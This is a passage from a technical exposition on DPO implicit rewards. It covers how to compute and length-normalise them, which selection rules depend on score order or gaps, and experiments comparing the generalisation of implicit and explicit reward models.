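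Im and colleagues illustrate the problem with three completions. The reference model assigns probability 0.4 to the completion the labeller rejected, 0.3 to the one the labeller preferred, and 0.3 to a third that never appears in training. Here are two possible results of training, with implicit rewards for $\beta=1$.

| Completion | Result 1: probability | Result 1: implicit reward | Result 2: probability | Result 2: implicit reward |
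|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.100 | −1.39 | 0.233 | −0.54 |
| Preferred | 0.200 | −0.41 | 0.467 | 0.44 |
| Unseen | 0.700 | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0 |

The preferred completion is twice as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so the DPO loss is identical. But best-of-n over all three completions would return the unseen one in the first case and the preferred one in the second. Training doesn't determine where the unseen completion ranks relative to the other two, so the ranking may be inaccurate. The missing offset doesn't affect the ranking, because it would shift all three scores equally.

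Falling probabilities also occur in practice. Lambert shows a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin between chosen and rejected completions widens while the log-probability of the chosen completions can drift down. Im and colleagues add a penalty, computed from length-normalised probabilities, that keeps the pair's total probability close to its original value. They chose this over estimating the partition function because preference datasets usually have only one pair of completions per prompt, too few for a good estimate.

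### Computing the score

To score a completion, the software first formats the prompt exactly as in training, including the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. It then appends the completion and converts the whole text into tokens. The policy and the reference model must receive the same tokens. They normally share a tokeniser, because the policy began as a copy of the reference model, but a changed template or an extra space can still produce different tokens.

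Each model then processes the prompt and completion in one forward pass. At each position in the completion, the software reads the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, and it adds these up. It works with logarithms because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for the computer to store. The score is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

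where $y_t$ is the completion's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $|y|$ the completion's length in tokens. For example, suppose a completion has three tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and the reference model 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The log-ratios are 0.22, 0.69 and 0, which sum to 0.92. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.092.

The sum should include the end-of-text token if training did, because the choice to stop is part of the completion's probability. It should exclude padding and the prompt's tokens. Including the prompt's tokens by mistake adds the same amount to the score of every completion of that prompt, which doesn't affect their ranking by total score but can change it if the software divides scores by length.

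A system that only ranks completions can omit $\beta$, which scales every score equally. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, compares the log-ratios of two completions directly, without $\beta$ or the partition function. But a system needs the $\beta$ used in training to convert the gap between two log-ratios into a preference probability. A gap of 10 corresponds to a 73% preference at $\beta=0.1$ and to near-certainty at $\beta=1$.

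The two models don't have to be in memory together. The software can score every completion with one model, save the sums, and then load the other.

Saving each token's log-ratio is also useful, because a single token can dominate the total. When Im and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO training, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in each response was most often about −10. A token that low can cancel the contributions of many others, so the lowest value is a sensible first check when a good completion gets a surprisingly low score.

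### Dividing by length

The formula above adds up one term per token, so long completions can get larger totals than short ones, and part of the reward gap between them can reflect length instead of quality. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes how the log-ratio tends to increase with length, which often makes DPO favour long, low-quality responses. The remedy it describes, length-normalised DPO, divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses the same approach for the same reason.

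Its $\beta$ of 5 isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used, because it multiplies a mean over tokens and theirs multiplies a sum. Multiplying the mean by 5 is the same as multiplying the sum by 0.1 for a 50-token response, or by 0.01 for a 500-token response.

Dividing by length can reverse a ranking. Suppose one completion has 200 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10, and another has 50 tokens and a total of 6. The longer one ranks higher by sum, but the shorter one ranks higher by mean, 0.12 to 0.05. If the totals were −10 and −6, the shorter one would rank higher by sum and the longer one by mean. Whether division favors short or long completions depends on the sign of the scores, which the missing offset affects.

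For this reason, dividing an ordinary DPO model's scores by length makes the ranking depend on the partition function again. In the four-completion example, let B be one token long and C two. Dividing their true rewards by length gives 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so B ranks higher. Dividing their implicit rewards by length gives 0.410 for B and 0.705 for C, so C ranks higher. The order changes because both completions start with the same offset, and the division halves it only for C.

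A policy trained with length-normalised DPO doesn't have this problem, because its training fitted the mean per-token log-ratio to the preferences. The safest rule is to score with the same quantity as the training loss, which is the sum for ordinary DPO and the mean for the length-normalised version.

Another option is to subtract a penalty proportional to length. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a length-regularised implicit reward, and an optimiser sets the penalty's coefficient to remove the length difference between winning and losing responses. The penalty can also change the ranking, as intended, but the prompt offset still cancels because it is the same for all completions.

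### When the reference model is unavailable

A developer may publish a DPO-trained policy without its reference model, or without stating which checkpoint served as the reference. Lambert and colleagues included DPO models in their main evaluation only when the reference model was available. When they scored ten DPO models without the reference model, the models did clearly worse.

The formula for the optimal policy explains the drop. Taking its logarithm gives

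$$\log\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)-\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every completion, but $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is not. Ranking by the policy alone therefore favors text that was already probable before preference training, which is why B beat C in the example. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) measured a version of this mismatch using average log-probability per token. After DPO training, ranking by average log-probability agreed with ranking by reward on only about 50% of the training pairs.

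Substituting another checkpoint for the missing one is also risky. The error is $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the true reference model and the substitute, and it varies across completions. If the substitute is an earlier checkpoint, the score also reflects what the policy learned between that checkpoint and the start of preference training, such as the format of the example answers it was trained on.

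Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a team that hasn't yet run DPO make a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred completions in the dataset. They did this for their dialogue experiments, starting from Pythia-2.8B. The resulting model is the right reference for the policy the team then trains, but this method can't recover the lost reference of an existing policy.

It is also possible to train a policy whose score never needs a reference model. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO around the reward

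$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x),$$

which takes one pass to compute instead of two. The division by length is essential here, because every extra token lowers a summed log-probability. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each sum to −13.9, while 100 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each sum to −35.7, even though each token of the longer text is more likely. SimPO's loss also requires the chosen completion to outscore the rejected one by a set margin.

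*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that SimPO's reward ranks completions in the same order as the likelihood that guides generation, whereas DPO's reward often doesn't. That likelihood is averaged per token, so the completion with the highest reward isn't necessarily the one the model is most likely to produce.

SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The benchmark evaluates the text a policy generates, so this result is only indirect evidence about how well SimPO's scores rank completions. It also doesn't justify using SimPO's formula on a policy trained with ordinary DPO, because DPO fits the log-ratio to the preferences, not the average log-probability.

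## Which selection rules need only the order and which need the gaps

An implicit reward differs from the underlying reward by an offset that depends only on the prompt, and software may also rescale or transform the scores. Whether these changes matter depends on how a system uses the scores. It may use the *order* of one prompt's completions (which completion scores higher), the *gaps* between their scores, or the *level* of those scores (how high they are in absolute terms, which matters when comparing them with a threshold or with another prompt's scores).

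An increasing transformation, such as taking the exponential of every score, keeps the order but can change the gaps and the level. Adding a prompt offset changes only the level. A rule uses only the order if its result stays the same after every increasing transformation. It uses the gaps if its result stays the same after every offset but changes after some increasing transformation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies rewards in a similar way for reinforcement learning in general, by identifying which changes to a reward leave an agent's behaviour the same.

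### Best-of-n needs the right completion on top

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function and let $y^*$ be the highest-scoring of $n$ completions. Then

$$r(x,y^*)\ge r(x,y_i)\ \text{for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(r(x,y^*))\ge g(r(x,y_i))\ \text{for every } i,$$

so $y^*$ still has the highest score. Because $g$ is strictly increasing, it creates no new ties, and it can even differ from prompt to prompt.

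In the earlier example, the four completions A, B, C and D had rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 1, so C ranks first either way. Rounding can break this rule. In double-precision arithmetic, the logistic function turns scores of 40 and 50 both into exactly 1, which creates a tie, so ranking the raw scores is safer.

The same function must apply to every completion of the prompt, so this guarantee doesn't cover dividing by length.

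For a single pool of candidates, best-of-n only needs the scorer to rank the best completion first. A pool of 16 completions contains 120 pairs, and the best completion appears in 15 of them. A scorer that ranks the best completion first but reverses the order of all the others has a pairwise accuracy of 12.5%, and best-of-n still returns the best completion. If a scorer swaps only the top two, its accuracy is 99.2%, but best-of-n returns the second-best completion.

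A scorer has to work on many pools, though, and a completion that is mediocre in one pool may be the best in another. To return the best completion from every possible pool, the scorer must order every pair correctly.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used only to choose among outputs doesn't need to predict preference probabilities accurately, although the Bradley–Terry model requires this. It only has to match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, a property the paper calls order consistency. Because labels are noisy, training can only maximise agreement with the order in the labels. The paper proves that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels also agrees with the true order with high probability.

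### A perfect ranker can be a poor training reward

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate ranker is optimal for best-of-n, regardless of the size of the gaps between its scores. The best any scorer can do with a given pool is return its best member. A perfect ranker does this for every pool, so the average true reward of the completions it selects is at least as high as any other scorer's.

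The same ranker can be a poor reward for *policy-gradient* training, a form of reinforcement learning that samples completions from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring completions more likely. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each completion, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

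$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\pi(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. A prompt offset raises $r$ and $\bar r$ equally, so it cancels. But if all the scores are close to their average, every gradient is close to zero.

In the four-completion example, the average reward under the reference model is 1.35, so the gradient for B is $0.3\times(2-1.35)=0.195$. Suppose a second scorer assigns 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 0.99 to A, B, C and D. The order is the same, so best-of-n returns the same completion from every pool. But the gradient for B is 0.00195, and with the same small learning rate, training takes about 100 times as many steps to reach the same policy.

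Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores by their variance over completions drawn from the policy. They prove that, for ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. They show that the higher derivatives also vanish when the variance is low, so the small initial gradient does not grow quickly.

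They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model only needs to score one good completion far above all the others. This second theorem assumes exact gradients and the simplified policy described above.

Multiplying the scores by a large number may not help. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled completions. Razin and colleagues argue that when the variance is low, noise may dominate these estimates, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Rescaling didn't change the pattern in their preliminary experiments.

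In their main experiment, they trained a Pythia-2.8B policy with several rewards on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the true reward. They made a perfect ranker by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, and trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's labels. On a common scale, the perfect ranker's rewards had a variance of 0.111, while the other five models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Those five ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own completions correctly. Yet the true reward rose more slowly with the perfect ranker than with less accurate models.

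After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

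### Statistical rejection sampling needs the gaps

Liu and colleagues use statistical rejection sampling to draw completions from the optimal policy of KL-regularised training, $\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, when they can sample only from the reference model.

The standard method accepts a draw $y$ with probability $\pi^*(y|x)/\big(M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, where $M$ is a constant large enough to keep this value at or below 1 for every completion. The smallest such $M$ is the largest ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. Substituting it gives the acceptance probability

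$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)}{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)}=\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

The partition function cancels, and so does any prompt offset, because it shifts $r$ and $r_{\max}$ equally. The scale doesn't cancel. The table shows the acceptance probabilities for the four-completion example with $\beta=1$.

| Completion | Original score | Acceptance probability | Doubled score | Acceptance probability |
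|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.135 | 2 | 0.018 |
| B | 2 | 0.368 | 4 | 0.135 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.002 |

Best-of-n returns C in both cases, but doubling the scores changes how often rejection sampling returns each completion. Each completion's share of the accepted draws is its reference probability times its acceptance probability, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. With the original scores, the shares are 33% A, 45% B, 20% C and 1% D, which match the optimal policy. With the doubled scores, C's share rises to 49% and A's falls to 11%. Halving $\beta$ would have the same effect.

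In practice, nobody knows the highest reward over all possible completions, so Liu and colleagues take $r_{\max}$ from the sampled candidates. They draw 64 completions of each prompt and keep eight, as follows:

1. Find the highest score among the remaining candidates.
2. For each candidate, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and accept the candidate if the number is below its acceptance probability.
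3. Remove the accepted candidates from the pool and repeat until there are eight.

The top remaining candidate has an acceptance probability of 1, so every full round accepts at least one candidate. The method is exact only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. If a pool lacks C, for example, $r_{\max}$ falls from 3 to 2, and the acceptance probabilities for A and B rise by the same factor, to 0.368 and 1. The first round therefore still accepts A and B in the right proportion, but it can't accept C.

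The scores in this procedure have an arbitrary offset. Liu and colleagues used a reward model that compares two completions and gives the probability that the first is better. They scored each candidate by comparing it with the same randomly drawn completion of the prompt and taking the log-odds that the candidate is better. A candidate with an 88% chance of beating this baseline scores about 2. If the comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model, a different baseline would shift all the scores for that prompt equally, and the acceptance probabilities wouldn't change.

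The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores affect which candidates are kept. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the procedure keeps the eight highest-scoring candidates, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches a random choice of eight. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries, training a policy on pairs formed from the kept candidates. The policy trained with $\beta=0.5$ had the highest win rate, even though the reward model that scored the candidates was also the judge.

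A more informative, independent test used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, as the judge. Training on candidates chosen by rejection sampling gave a win rate of 71.9% against the dataset's target summaries, compared with 69.0% for training on plain samples. For dialogue, the figures were 41.0% and 39.6%. These gains are modest, but human raters saw a larger difference when choosing the best of three summaries. They picked the rejection-sampling model's summary 48% of the time, the plain-sample model's 10% of the time, and that of a third model, trained directly on the original human preferences, 21% of the time.

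An implicit reward is enough for this procedure, but using it with the $\beta$ from training achieves little. The term $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ then equals the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Multiplying it by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ gives $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, so the accepted draws follow the trained policy, and sampling from that policy directly would take less compute. A smaller $\beta$ favours high-scoring completions more strongly. *Soft best-of-n*, which picks one of $n$ candidates with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, also depends on the gaps but not on the offset.

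### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. When one network has to serve many prompts and can't be optimal on all of them, the offset also doesn't change which achievable policy is best, because its average over the training prompts adds the same amount to every policy's objective.

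Other increasing transformations change the optimum. Squaring the four rewards gives 1, 4, 9 and 0, which keeps their order but, with $\beta=1$, raises the optimal policy's probability for C from 20% to 96%. A team that replaces one reward model with another that ranks equally well may therefore get a very different policy from the same training settings. Changing $\beta$ can correct a difference in scale, but not a transformation such as squaring, which widens some gaps more than others.

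### What best-of-n data teach a reward model

Best-of-n can also supply the pairs for training a reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* analyses this case under the assumption that the best candidate is always the one with the highest true reward. In the simplest version, the chosen completion is the best of $N$ draws from a base model, and the rejected completion is a separate draw from the same model. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training then recovers

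$$r_{\text{learned}}(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{BoN}}(y|x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y|x)}+c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{BoN}}$ is the distribution of the best of $N$ draws and $c(x)$ is a prompt offset. This reward puts any two completions in the same order as the true reward.

The learned reward doesn't recover the gaps in the true reward. By the earlier formula for the best-of-n policy, the log-ratio is approximately $\log N+(N-1)\log Q(y)$, where $Q(y)$ is the share of the base model's completions that score lower than $y$. $Q(y)$ depends only on the completion's rank. If C's true reward in the example were 300 instead of 3, the labels and the learned reward would be the same.

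The learned gaps depend on $N$ and on the base model. With $N=8$, the gap between a median completion and one that outscores 90% of the others is 4.1, while the gap between the 90% and 99% points is 0.7. With $N=16$, the same two gaps are 8.8 and 1.4. A gap of 4.1 converts to a probability of 98%. This is the chance that the better completion is the chosen one when the two form a training pair, not the share of people who would prefer it.

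Such a reward is suitable for best-of-n, but using it in statistical rejection sampling can unexpectedly reproduce the best-of-$N$ distribution used to make the training data. With $\beta=1$ and draws from the base model, the target is $P_{\text{base}} \cdot P_{\text{BoN}}/P_{\text{base}} = P_{\text{BoN}}$. KL-regularised training with the base model as the reference has the same optimum.

In practice, teams usually take the rejected completion from the same $N$ candidates, either at random or by choosing the worst. Because the chosen completion is the best of the pool, the better completion in each pair is always the one preferred. Training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, so no finite set of scores is optimal unless something limits their size. For a suitably bounded class of reward models, the paper proves that as $N$ grows, the learned gaps approach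 those learned when rejected completions are drawn independently.

These pairs don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In a related case, where no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the preferences, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that supplied the completions, so gaps learned from one model's completions may not hold for another's.

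Gaps also affect how easily a reward model learns the order. An estimated reward misorders a pair only if its error exceeds the gap, so larger errors leave the order intact when the gap is wide. Increasing $N$ widens the gaps, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top completions, with fewer involving the middle of the range.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* tested this trade-off on UltraFeedback prompts, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but the $N=2$ setup needed half as many generations. A large $N$ therefore makes sense when labels are scarce, and a small one when labels are easy to get. In a simulation with at least 8,192 pairs, $N=2$ matched or beat larger values, but this reversal didn't appear in the UltraFeedback data.

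The choice of candidates also matters, because the gap between two completions grows with the share of the base model's completions that fall between them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, making low-scoring responses more common in the pool gave the clearest improvement in accuracy, while making high-scoring ones more common substantially reduced it. According to the paper, this is because mediocre responses lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones, and so widen the gap that matters for safety.

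### Comparing the rules

The table lists what each use of the scores needs and how it responds to two changes, with $\beta$ and any threshold held fixed. One change adds the same offset to all of a prompt's scores, and this offset can differ between prompts, as the one missing from an implicit reward does. The other change doubles every score.

| Use of the scores | What it needs | Does a prompt offset change the result? | Does doubling the scores change the result? |
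|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order, at the top only | No | No |
| Keeping the top $k$, or the best and worst, for each prompt | Order | No | No |
| Bradley–Terry preference probability | Gaps | No | Yes |
| Soft best-of-n | Gaps | No | Yes |
| Statistical rejection sampling | Gaps | No | Yes |
| Optimum of KL-regularised training | Gaps | No | Yes |
| Speed of policy-gradient training | Gaps | No | Yes |
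| Keeping the highest scores across many prompts | Level | Yes | No |
| Keeping every completion above a fixed threshold | Level | Yes | Yes |

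## How accurately implicit rewards rank pairs of completions

A prompt offset can't change which of two completions scores higher. Whether the higher-scoring completion is better depends on what the scorer has learned, which only experiments can show. The fairest experiments train two copies of one language model on the same labelled pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, one with an added output head (an explicit reward model) and the other with DPO (an implicit reward). Any difference in pairwise accuracy then comes from how the two compute scores, or from training settings such as the learning rate.

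### An early comparison across datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), each on one of three preference datasets. Arena contains users' choices between two chatbots' answers, HH-RLHF has human choices between responses in longer conversations, and UltraFeedback has choices made by GPT-4. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets, including summaries and WebGPT's answers.

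| Model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
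| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

Implicit and explicit reward models both average about 77% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. The explicit model is more accurate in every row on the other datasets, by 2.8 points on average. Changing the dataset has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 13 points for implicit rewards and 10 for explicit ones.

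Two further experiments with Gemma-2B changed the prompts and the responses separately. The first trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The second kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through several rounds of DPO, with GPT-4 labelling the new pairs. The implicit reward was less accurate in both. The second experiment is closer to best-of-n, where the scorer ranks completions from the current generator but was often trained on pairs from other models. Across all five shifted settings (the three training datasets in the table and these two experiments), Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at most.

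The explicit reward model is more accurate on average, but not in every comparison. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was more accurate in four of the 15 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data. When trained on Arena, for example, it correctly ordered 68.8% of the pairs in Nectar, another chat dataset, compared with 67.8% for the explicit model. When trained on HH-RLHF, it correctly ordered 64.0% of the same pairs, compared with 68.9% for the explicit model.

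Training settings can change accuracy by nearly as much as the average gap. For Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, the accuracy of the implicit reward ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, a difference of 2.4 points, across the values of $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of training passes that the team tried. The team chose the settings by accuracy on familiar data, so they may not be the best ones for unfamiliar data.

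### How one training step changes each reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap arises because an implicit reward depends more on a completion's particular words and an explicit reward more on its meaning. Yong Lin is an author of both comparisons, so they aren't fully independent.

A language model turns any text into a vector of numbers, its *hidden representation* $h$, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model has one extra vector, $u$, and its reward is the inner product $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A language model has a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the inner product of each row with the representation of the text so far and converts the results into probabilities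 for the next token.

To keep the mathematics readable, the researchers assume that the representations stay fixed and that training changes only the vector $u$ or the matrix. Suppose training takes one step, with a small learning rate $\eta$, on a prompt $x$ with a chosen completion $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The explicit reward of some other completion $y'$ of a prompt $x'$ then changes by

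$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y')=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle,\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)\big).$$

The weight $g$ has the same form as the one in DPO's gradient and is always positive. The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen completion's than to the rejected one's. The words of the three completions affect this change only through their representations. If "yes" and "certainly" have similar representations, a step that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

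The implicit reward changes by a longer expression. Leaving out terms of order $\eta^2$, it is

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y')\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\left[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_c)\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},h_{x,y_{c,<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}(y_r)\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},h_{x,y_{r,<l}}\big\rangle\right].$$

The sums compare every position $k$ in the new completion with every position $l$ in the training completion. Each comparison uses the representations of the text before those positions, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens at them. For a training completion $v$, which is either $y_c$ or $y_r$, the coefficient is

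$$\rho_{kl}(v)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_l]-\pi(y'_k|x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l|x',y'_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi(t|x',y'_{<k})\,\pi(t|x,v_{<l}),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_l]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $t$ runs over the vocabulary.

A small example shows why the first term matters. Suppose that, in both contexts, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "perhaps" 0.1. The last term is $0.25+0.16+0.01=0.42$. If the chosen and new completions both have "yes" at this position, the coefficient is $1-0.5-0.5+0.42=0.42$. If the new one has "certainly" instead, the coefficient is $0-0.4-0.5+0.42=-0.48$. When the contexts are similar, the inner product is positive, so this part of the step raises the reward of completions with "yes" and lowers the reward of completions with "certainly".

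The sign is negative because next-token probabilities sum to 1. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from its alternatives, and a good synonym is usually among the most likely of these. The rejected completion contributes terms of the opposite sign, so a synonym of a rejected word can gain reward in the same way.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues also prove that, under narrow conditions, this can stop an implicit reward from generalising at all. The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed, every training completion is a single token, and both kinds of model can order every training pair correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the policy starts as the reference model. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appear as completions in the training data.

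Under these conditions both models eventually reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the representations are. Each training pair compares two tokens after the same prompt, so the sum that normalises their probabilities cancels, and the gradient changes only those two tokens' matrix rows. The rows of unseen tokens keep their initial values, which are the same as the reference model's. Any two unseen tokens therefore have equal implicit rewards, and the usual definition of accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

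By the theorem, after enough training, the explicit model correctly orders at least the test pairs that the vector $u^*$ orders correctly. This vector separates the representations of the chosen training completions from those of the rejected ones with the widest margin. If the representations don't distinguish good answers from bad ones in a consistent direction, this guarantee is weak.

Real completions are long, and most of their tokens occur somewhere in the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case. It also depends heavily on each completion being a single token. Once two longer completions diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts and the normalising sums no longer cancel, so training also changes the scores of tokens it has never seen. Those scores can move in either direction, and accuracy can fall below 50%. The theorem also doesn't rule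 out success with new prompts. Razin and colleagues mention a proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts when the completions are the same as in training.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test whether the effect holds outside the theorem, the researchers first ran a deliberately simple experiment, this time training all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained on 80 prompts, starting from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested on those prompts and 40 new ones. On the original answers, both explicit and implicit rewards had perfect accuracy. When the answers were replaced with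 paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards stayed perfect, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones.

An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit rewards put nearly every pair in the wrong order, which is much worse than guessing. This happened at every learning rate and value of $\beta$ that the team tried. The choice of phrases may have made the result more extreme. The agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected answers but none of the chosen ones, so a scorer that has learned to penalise that opening would lower their scores before reaching the answer. Such a scorer would still be relying on wording, which is what the test is meant to detect. But because the experiment used eight stock phrases and 50 passes through the data, we can infer little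 about ordinary preference data from the size of the effect.

The larger experiments used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with three random seeds. For chat, the team trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on held-out pairs, on GPT-4.1's paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of those pairs, and on mathematics and code. For mathematics, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to mathematical problems. The table gives the average accuracies.

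| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench's mathematics pairs | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

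The RewardMATH results are the most worrying for anyone who uses an implicit reward, because high held-out accuracy did not carry over to similar data. The implicit reward ordered 97% of the held-out pairs correctly, as many as the explicit model, but did hardly better than guessing on mathematics pairs from another source. Razin and colleagues classify the second set as a change of wording within the same subject, but the problems also differ, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

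The chat results support the explanation less clearly. Rewriting the answers lowered the accuracy of the explicit models by 8.7 points and that of the implicit rewards by 4.4, though the explicit models were still more accurate. Because one model rewrote both answers in each pair, it may also have removed differences in style that helped either scorer recognise the better one. The paraphrases mostly preserved the meaning. The researchers judged 39 of 40 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as doubtful.

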